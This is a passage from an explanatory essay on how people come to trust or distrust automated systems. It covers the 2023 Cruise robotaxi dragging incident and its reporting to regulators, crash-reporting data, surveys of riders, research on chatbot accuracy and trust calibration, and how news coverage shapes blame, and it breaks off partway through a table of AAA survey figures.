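On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

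Cruise staff met California's motor vehicle department the next day and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA.

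The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

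The collision was weak evidence about how often Cruise's cars crashed, because another driver had started it. The dragging was more serious, because an attentive human driver would have realized that someone might be under the car. The omission arguably did the most damage. Regulators learn about most driverless crashes from the companies, so once they knew that one report had left out the worst part, they had reason to doubt the others. In 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a driverless taxi if companies were transparent about safety (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

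### What the federal crash reports count

Companies filed those written reports under a 2021 NHTSA order, which requires them to report certain crashes if a driverless or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA issued the order to find defects, but the reports have become the main public source on driverless crashes, and Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both take their crash counts from them.

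NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most severe crashes, and they report milder ones monthly, according to the Federal Register. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. The rules also now set a minimum level of damage for reporting milder driverless crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a crash that companies no longer have to report, in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequences.

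These changes should make the data cleaner. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records describing 977 incidents. After they removed events such as a parking gate striking a car, 736 crashes remained. A reasonable person might have reported 159 of those to the police. But the new rules also mean that counts from before and after June 2025 are no longer comparable. If reports fell that summer, the reason may simply be that companies had stopped reporting scratches.

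The order still doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and crash counts can mislead without that information. Teoh and colleagues attribute 16 reportable driverless crashes to Waymo in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The number nearly tripled, but Waymo drove more than four times as far, so its crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Cruise had 38 such crashes in 2023, more than twice as many as Waymo, but without comparable mileage nobody can tell whether its cars were more dangerous.

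Researchers can learn some things from the crash reports even without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison covers every company that reports but gives no crash rates. IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location. Companies could do this easily because they already know how far their cars drive, and it would let the public distinguish good operators from bad ones. At present, only one company has chosen to publish its mileage, so outsiders can't check the crash rates of the others.

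### People who have ridden and people who haven't

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seventy-one percent said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, and only 7% said extremely or very comfortable. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a University of Texas survey of 8,567 adults in which 25% were at least somewhat comfortable with riding alone in one. The questions were worded differently, but the results were similar. AAA's survey in early 2025 found that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one.

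Some of this wariness may not be undertrust. Pew asked about "a driverless car", which could mean a Waymo or a car from a company that publishes no mileage, so someone who would trust only the Waymo had no good way to answer. People can also feel uneasy about riding in a car they believe rarely crashes, just as many nervous airline passengers know that flying is safe.

Some people may trust the cars too much. About a quarter of respondents in the Texas survey said they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than a human-driven one, because they expect the software to stop it. Waymo's good record with pedestrians comes mostly from encounters with people who had not stepped out on that expectation.

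Pew found that among the 5% of people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. J.D. Power, which surveys consumers about cars, has also found much more confidence among people who have taken a driverless taxi.

The same numbers could arise even if riding created no trust, because people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to ride. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 people are very comfortable to begin with, and 20 of them take a ride, along with 30 of the other 930. If riding changes nobody's mind, 20 of the 50 riders (40%) are very comfortable, compared with 50 of the 950 non-riders (about 5%). This requires very comfortable people to be about nine times as likely to ride as others.

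The Texas survey found differences of that size. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 64, and those with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. The groups that ride most also tend to report feeling more comfortable. Riders mostly live in or visit the few cities with a service, where they may have watched the cars drive well for months. Riding probably reassures some people, but the surveys can't show how many. A company could find out by giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers.

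Even if riding does create trust, one ride is poor evidence of safety. A five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of an injury crash at Waymo's rate, and about 1 in 53,000 at the human rate. A passenger would almost certainly arrive unhurt in either case, and also in a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver. The passenger does learn whether the car brakes smoothly and waits for pedestrians, which is useful, but Cruise's passengers mostly had smooth rides too.

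### How safe people want the cars to be

Many people would accept driverless cars only if they were much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked people in China what levels of traffic risk they would accept from driverless and human-driven cars, and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them.

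The head of America's association of state highway safety offices complains that people have expected these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found through modelling that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would usually prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But people might ask for more than a slight improvement for several reasons, only some of which are mistaken.

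One reason for the public's wariness is that people overrate their own driving. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students thought they were safer than the group's median driver, though at most half could be. To people who think they are well above average, a car that is a little safer than average will seem less safe than driving themselves.

These drivers may still be right that they are safer than average, because a few very bad drivers raise the average. If 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other 90% have a crash rate 44% below average. A careful driver among that 90% would need a car at least 44% safer than average to avoid taking on more risk. By Waymo's figures, its cars easily meet that standard, with about a third as many injury crashes per mile as the careful driver. A car only 20% safer than average would increase that driver's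 risk.

Loss of control is another reason. In the Texas survey, 74% of people wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong, and in a 2018 survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, 84% wanted the option to drive even in a self-driving vehicle. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the size of that difference, but few doubt that choice affects how much risk people accept.

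Manual control may make an automated car less safe, because drivers who supervise a reliable system are often slow to take over. A desire for control also can't fully explain why someone would prefer an ordinary taxi, since the passenger doesn't drive that either. But a taxi driver risks dying in a crash and can go to prison for causing one recklessly. Passengers may reasonably find that reassuring, even though drivers with the same incentives crash more often than Waymos do.

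Driverless cars also pose a risk to people who, unlike their passengers, haven't chosen to take it, such as cyclists, road workers and children near schools. If these cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 20, some of those 20 people might have lived had humans kept driving, because machines make different mistakes. The lower total would be little comfort to their families. That is a reason to want a larger improvement before imposing the new risk, and to give the people exposed to it some say, though it isn't a good reason to prefer 100 deaths.

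Waymo reports that its cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which already exceeds the standard Liu and colleagues estimated. If that standard would satisfy most Americans, then they haven't heard about the record, don't believe it, or are uncomfortable for other reasons.

### Objections that safer cars would not answer

Some opposition to driverless taxis has little to do with crashes. The cars threaten the jobs of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and the Teamsters union has campaigned for laws that would keep human operators in vehicles. A driver who opposes Waymo for this reason may have an accurate view of its safety. Better safety figures would worry that driver more, because they make the service more likely to expand.

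Residents also complain that the cars get in the way. In San Francisco, Waymos have repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles and held up traffic. Local officials have little power over the cars because state agencies regulate them, and the state senator Dave Cortese has accused Waymo of expanding with "as little local control as possible" (quoted by Baron). Three quarters of people in the Texas survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

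More traffic would also be a drawback, and it could reduce the safety benefit. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That figure is too low for trips that replace human driving. With 82% fewer crashes per mile, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a trip that replaces a train journey removes no human driving from the road, so it adds a small risk of a crash however safe the car is.

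Accountability may be the hardest of these objections to answer. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation, which it must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no automatic fine, so a human driver would still face a more immediate penalty for the same turn.

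## Chatbots: fluent answers and uneven reliability

A driverless taxi does one job, so its crash rate per mile is a good guide to how far to trust it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions about tax, rashes, Shakespeare and this morning's news, and it may be excellent at one and poor at another, so any single level of trust in it is wrong for many questions. Its users are like the people in the two-system example, except that the 99% system and the 70% system share a text box, and nothing on the screen shows which one produced the answer.

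People who are out of their depth often hesitate or phrase things unclearly, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The models learned to do this from vast amounts of competent prose, so they can write equally smooth sentences about a real court case and an invented one. Researchers call a model's plausible but false statements hallucinations.

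### How often the answers are wrong

In the largest test of an everyday use, journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The headline is slightly unfair, because the most common problem was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The media organizations also compete with chatbots for an audience, which gives them a reason to be strict.

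The products differed widely from this average. According to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, 76% of Gemini's answers had problems. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication got similar overall results.

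The links that chatbots give as sources can also be wrong, so readers can't always use them to check an answer. Every day in September 2025, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok and Aria for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link to an article on each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and that the article fully matched the chatbot's summary in only 142 of those cases. One of ChatGPT's summaries claimed that an incident had reignited a debate about rural road safety, but the article described no such debate.

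With health questions, reliability also depends on who is asking. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Given the full descriptions, these models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models in their own words named one less than 35% of the time, so someone who had read only the 95% figure would expect far too much. Their rate was no better than that of people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

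On legal research questions, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found false or unsupported claims in 43% of GPT-4's answers and in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist tools sold by legal publishers. Published error rates often describe models that companies have already replaced, and newer models would probably do better on all these tests. But a company can suddenly change the model behind a familiar name, so a good record may belong to an earlier system, as it did with the 737 MAX. Answers can also change from one day to the next, as suggested by the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity.

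Error rates also don't capture some failures. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

### Guessing from what people find hard

Most users have never seen figures like these, so they have to guess which questions a chatbot will get right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people base these guesses on how hard a question is for humans. Such guesses can be badly wrong. For example, ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

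Their laboratory experiments used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and failed about as often on the easiest as on the hardest.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person had, with bonuses for accuracy. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although it solved around 80% of both. Their trust varied with the difficulty of the problem, which was unrelated to ChatGPT's performance.

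The participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one more problem and revised an earlier prediction. A success raised their estimate more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy for people. A success on a very hard problem raised the prediction by an estimated 13 points more than a success on a very easy one, and a failure on a very easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one. These would be sensible inferences about a student, because someone who can't add fractions is unlikely to manage calculus, but ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more informative than its failures on hard ones.

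Another experiment tested whether this habit leads to bad decisions. People assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw each result. They then chose which of the two should do a final set of easy problems and a final set of hard ones.

| Who does the problems | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do both | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
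| AI does both | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Humans do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |

Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest saw a plain "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73%. The black box lowered people's average opinion of the AI, but it also helped them use it for the right problems. The evidence that it helped is less certain, because these groups had fewer than 60 people each. In an earlier run with 309 people, the black box again made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems were hard for humans.

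Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half the participants saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, and half saw stranger ones. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable mistake was to explain where to install a car seat, and the stranger one was to discuss brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless.

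The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their stated trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used Dewey in the following three weeks, so the evidence on actual use is weaker.

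This experiment changed average trust but did not test whether parents could tell Dewey's good answers from its bad ones. Strange mistakes may be safer than plausible ones, because a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once. Plausible mistakes are easier to miss and reduce trust in the chatbot less.

Current models would solve nearly all of these school problems, so that mismatch has probably disappeared. But people will still misjudge chatbots in this way wherever a chatbot's weak points differ from a person's.

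### Confidence that users don't see

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and those with a higher probability are more often right. Users normally see the text but not the probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose as a result.

Researchers showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants had little expertise in the exam subjects. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The models' own probabilities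 scored 75% to 78%, while people's ratings scored 59% or 60%.

Calibration was poor too. To measure it, the researchers sorted the ratings into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. If average confidence in a band is 90% and 60% of the answers are right, that band is off by 30 points. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

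In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People were less confident in answers that expressed uncertainty. To find out whether such wording could also improve people's judgement, Steyvers and colleagues picked out the ratings where it happened to match the model's probability, with "I am not sure" for a low probability and "I am sure" for a high one. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The match is essential because a chatbot that added "I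 am not sure" to everything would lower average trust without helping users decide which answers to doubt.

This result comes from sorting ratings that people had already given, so it still needs to be tested with a chatbot that matches its wording to its probabilities as it answers. Matching the wording also didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. They had learned that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside an experiment they could look it up, and most of the benefit would probably come from that.

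### Disclosing limits and requiring checks

A maker could instead describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this in 2025 on 418 people in Britain. It used a program that classifies pictures of skin lesions, not a chatbot. Each person judged 15 of the program's predictions. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions and three groups saw various examples. A fifth group saw a confident and an unconfident example, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

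Learning about this weakness did not make people warier. The fifth group's average trust in individual predictions was 73%, compared with 67% in the group that saw no examples. The two groups also differed on some measures of calibration but not on others. The disclosure may have had little to do with the difference in trust, because the fifth group had also seen examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw a confident and an unconfident example but no disclosure, and that difference in trust was small enough to be due to chance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The study did not separately test whether disclosure helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

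Another approach is to make people stop and check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built CoSLR, which uses language models to find and summarize research papers. Users must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

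Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that about a third of users would accept unverified summaries. The worry is reasonable, since an interface can require a click but not careful reading. But the ratings are self-reports after a brief trial, not observations of people working on a real review. Nobody tried a version without checkpoints, so the study cannot show whether checkpoints raised or lowered average trust. It also did not test whether users could tell good summaries from bad ones, and a rating of 4 is overtrust only if the summaries are too unreliable to justify it.

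### A program that calculates the gap

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust during a conversation. It keeps two estimates between 0 and 1. H is how much the user trusts the chatbot, and M is how trustworthy the chatbot is. The gap between them is

Δ = H − M

If Δ is above a threshold τ, the program classes the user as trusting too much and warns them to check the output. If Δ is below −τ, it classes the user as trusting too little and encourages them to rely on the output. The researchers set τ at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring so that the program would react sooner where the risks were higher.

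In one session, a person without legal training worked on a legal task while a hidden researcher planted flaws in some of the answers.

| Point in the session | H | M | Δ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Too little trust |
| First planted flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Too little trust |
| User's next ratings | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Too much trust |
| Second planted flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Too much trust |
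| User rates the flawed answer | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Too much trust |
| Chatbot corrects an answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Well matched |

The second flaw lowered M to 0.492. The user had not yet rated the flawed answer, so H was still 0.876 and the gap was 0.876 − 0.492 = 0.384, more than six times the threshold. After the user rated the answer, H fell and the gap shrank to 0.158, still above the threshold for a warning.

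M is the weak point because nobody had measured how often the chatbot got these legal tasks right. Every session, whatever the task, started with M at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general set of exam questions called MMLU. M then changed only when the hidden researcher recorded an event and judged how serious it was. If the chatbot was right only 55% of the time, the user's initial gap should have been 0.658 − 0.55 = +0.108, and the program should have warned against too much trust instead of encouraging more.

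All 15 participants began the study classed as trusting too little, only because none had an initial H as high as the exam score. During the conversation, H depends mostly on whether the user accepts the answers, so it measures reliance at least as much as trust.

Warnings alone had little effect. H stayed the same in 21 of the 26 cases in which the program classed users as trusting too much and displayed only a warning. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of apparent overtrust, but M rose automatically whenever the researcher recorded a correction. Neither result shows that users became better at telling good answers from bad. Under the planned thresholds, 103 of the 144 recorded steps called for a message, and users might learn to ignore such frequent messages, as crews do with false alarms.

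Ding and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They recommend basing the initial M on evidence about the kind of task at hand, or making no judgement until that evidence exists. That would help, but users still could not work out which answer to doubt from a single M for the whole chatbot.

### What people say and what they do

People use chatbots more than their stated trust suggests. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Although 79% used language models at least weekly, only six people expressed unrestricted trust in them. About two thirds of users had noticed hallucinations. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. The researchers recruited partly through their own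 university and LinkedIn, so the sample probably overrepresents keen users.

Many people also skip the checks that their doubts seem to call for. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and a 2025 survey by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The others would not discover broken or mismatched links like those Roy found in Québec.

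Fewer people choose chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, which Markowska cites, 7% of people who follow news online used AI assistants for it, as did 15% of those under 25. The low figures might mean that people know chatbots are weak on news, or just that they are used to getting it elsewhere. Many also read AI answers without choosing to, because Google displays them above its search results.

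Low trust in chatbots can be consistent with frequent use, since someone who asks for birthday-party ideas loses little if the ideas are bad. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of users said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct.

Checking a chatbot's answers more carefully when the stakes are higher is a good rule, and it limits the harm from mistakes. But low stakes don't make an answer more likely to be right. A chatbot may be more accurate about a common medicine than about a local council meeting, yet a user who considers only the stakes will trust it more about the meeting.

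## How news of accidents shapes attitudes to machines and AI

Chatbot users can catch some mistakes themselves, but few people have that kind of experience with driverless cars or the software that calculates welfare benefits. Most of what people know about these systems comes from the news. Journalists look for unusual events, so they cover crashes involving a new machine far more thoroughly than ordinary crashes, and they seldom mention how often the machine works.

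### Counting stories instead of crashes

Suppose human drivers in one region crash five times per million miles and driverless cars crash once. In a year, people drive 1,000 million miles there and driverless cars drive 10 million. The press reports every driverless crash but only one in a thousand human crashes.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1,000 million | 10 million |
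| Crashes | 5,000 | 10 |
| News stories | 5 | 10 |
| Crashes per million miles | 5 | 1 |
| News stories per million miles | 0.005 | 1 |

Someone who counts the stories would think driverless cars have twice as many crashes as human drivers. A more careful reader, who knows that driverless cars drive only 1% as many miles, would divide the stories by the miles and conclude that they are 200 times as dangerous. They are actually one fifth as dangerous, so this estimate is 1,000 times too high. Dividing by miles is normally the right correction, but here it makes the error worse because the press covered the two kinds of crash at such different rates.

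Wider use adds to the bad impression. If the driverless cars become twice as safe next year but drive ten times as far, the number of accident stories rises from 10 to 50.

Every story in this example could be accurate, and ten crashes in 10 million miles is the correct rate for the driverless cars. Readers misjudge the cars' safety because they don't have the crash rate for human drivers to compare it with, which a reporter could supply in one sentence.

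### When one failure is evidence about many machines

Editors have good reason to give a driverless crash more space. Readers learn almost nothing about other drivers when a drunk driver hits a cyclist, but when a Waymo drives into a closed freeway lane, thousands of other cars are running the same software. The Lion Air crash was likewise a warning about every 737 MAX, and early publicity about Horizon's false shortfalls would have been valuable because thousands of branches used the system.

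How far people should generalise from one machine's failure depends on what it has in common with other machines. Suppose someone thinks 5% of American states have a serious fault in their benefits software, and then hears that Michigan does. If Arkansas uses an unrelated program, the estimate for Arkansas should stay at about 5%. If there is an even chance that Arkansas bought the same program with the same fault, the estimate should rise to 52.5%, which is half of 100% plus half of 5%.

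In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied how people generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms, in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the new figure, as in the original news report, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong. The average rating, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

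The gap of half a point was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see other humans as members of their own group, and so as individuals, but see algorithms as an outside group whose members are much alike. In another of their experiments, participants rated algorithms in different states 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. People who knew more about AI generalised just as much as those who knew less.

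Every group in the main experiments read about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect a lower opinion of algorithms from the start. But when participants learned that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which had very little in common, their average rating for a second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 they gave a second person. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, that information should not have narrowed it.

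Generalising can also put people off services they need. Some participants read about an algorithm's failure, then said how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits in a state that used an algorithm. Others read about a person's failure and answered the same question about a state that used a person. The first group said they would be somewhat less likely to apply.

Longoni and colleagues suspect that such inferences are often unwarranted, because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers. This argument is reasonable for benefits software, though two states may share a supplier, but weaker for chatbots, since many products with different names run on the same few language models. Readers can seldom tell from a news story whether others use the same system, so the most useful thing a reporter could add is who else uses it.

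Reassurance about human oversight can also mislead people. In a further experiment, the gap disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. They did not learn whether that person would catch mistakes, and human checks can be weak, as when radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms.

### Blame for identical crashes

If people hold machines to a different standard, the same crash will damage a machine's reputation more than a driver's. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) reports a Cardiff University test of this idea with 206 people in Britain. Participants imagined being a passenger in six situations, such as a child running out from between parked cars. Half read that the driver was an automated system and half that it was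 an experienced person, both with an "impeccable safety record". Each situation had three versions, ending in a near miss, a minor accident or an injury.

People blamed the automated system more in five of the six situations, but only if there was a collision. They blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved a pedestrian and a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to foresee that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road. In a follow-up with 200 people, they varied how predictable each accident was. For example, a pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. Participants blamed the human more when the accident was predictable and the automated system more when it was not. The effect was small, but it suggests that people expect machines to react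 fast and humans to think ahead, and blame each for failing to do so.

Zhang and colleagues also found a sign of the generalising that Longoni and colleagues describe. Participants' trust in the automated car after an accident correlated with their earlier trust in the technology at 0.5 to 0.6. For the human driver, the correlations were no higher than 0.3. Participants seemed to judge the car by their view of the technology in general, but the driver as an individual.

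Professional training does not stop people from judging machines more harshly than humans. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave hypothetical cases to 967 judges, almost all American. In one case, a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone, after glare from a mirrored building interfered with either the driver's vision or a driverless taxi's sensors. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it was driverless and 43% when a human was driving. The pedestrian could recover money only if the taxi was at least half to blame, and 67% of judges found that it was in the driverless version, compared with 51% in the human-driven version.

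A second set of judges decided how much to award a pedestrian for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average was $330,000 if the taxi was driverless and $256,000 if a person was driving. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each version. But 13% of judges awarded nothing when a person was driving, compared with 6% when the taxi was driverless. More than a fifth of judges gave no figure.

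Finding a company more at fault than a human driver for the same crash is easier to defend than awarding higher damages for the same injury. Engineers have months to test a sensor against glare, while a driver has a moment to react, and a ruling against a company may lead it to fix every car it runs. Neither argument justifies awarding more money for the same concussion. If courts routinely treated companies this way, a company whose taxis were as safe as human drivers would pay more for its crashes than they do, which could also delay safer cars.

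The pattern can reverse when a person and a machine share the driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian while either the person or the machine drove and the other could step in. If only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies, but less than 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

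The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of partly automated cars, led by Peng Liu, that seems to contradict this. People assigned more blame when the automation had caused a crash than when the driver had, and thought the victim should get more compensation. But in each of the crashes Liu's team compared, only the driver or the automation was at fault, whereas Awad and colleagues found their gap when both were at fault in the same crash. The wording may also have mattered, as Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu's team described the machine's failure as a malfunction and the driver's as inattentiveness.

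Both results could therefore be right. If so, driverless cars will tend to get too much blame, while driver assistance may get too little because there is usually a careless driver to blame instead. The jury in the Key Largo case put most of the blame on the driver, as Awad and colleagues' results would predict. People who blame such crashes on bad drivers have little reason to trust the system less, even if it made the drivers inattentive.

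### Opinion after the crashes of 2016 and 2018

Real crashes have affected attitudes less consistently than the experiments might suggest. On 30 June 2016 Americans learned that a Tesla driver using Autopilot had died in a crash in Florida in May. Fortune reported that when the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July, interest in self-driving cars had dropped by about three percentage points in six weeks, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten. A Boston Consulting Group survey in three countries that July found no significant change from the year before. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car had slipped a little in America and Germany and risen in China.

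Opinion moved much more in 2018. On 18 March an Uber test car, with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in California, killing its driver. According to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018), the share of Americans who considered self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in January to 50% at the end of March. The share who considered them safer fell from 33% to 27%. Each poll had about 2,200 respondents, so sampling error can't explain a change of 14 points.

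AAA's surveys cover a longer period. The figures up to April 2018 come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, and the 2019 figure comes from the title of an AAA release that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite.

| Date of AAA survey or release | Americans afraid of self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
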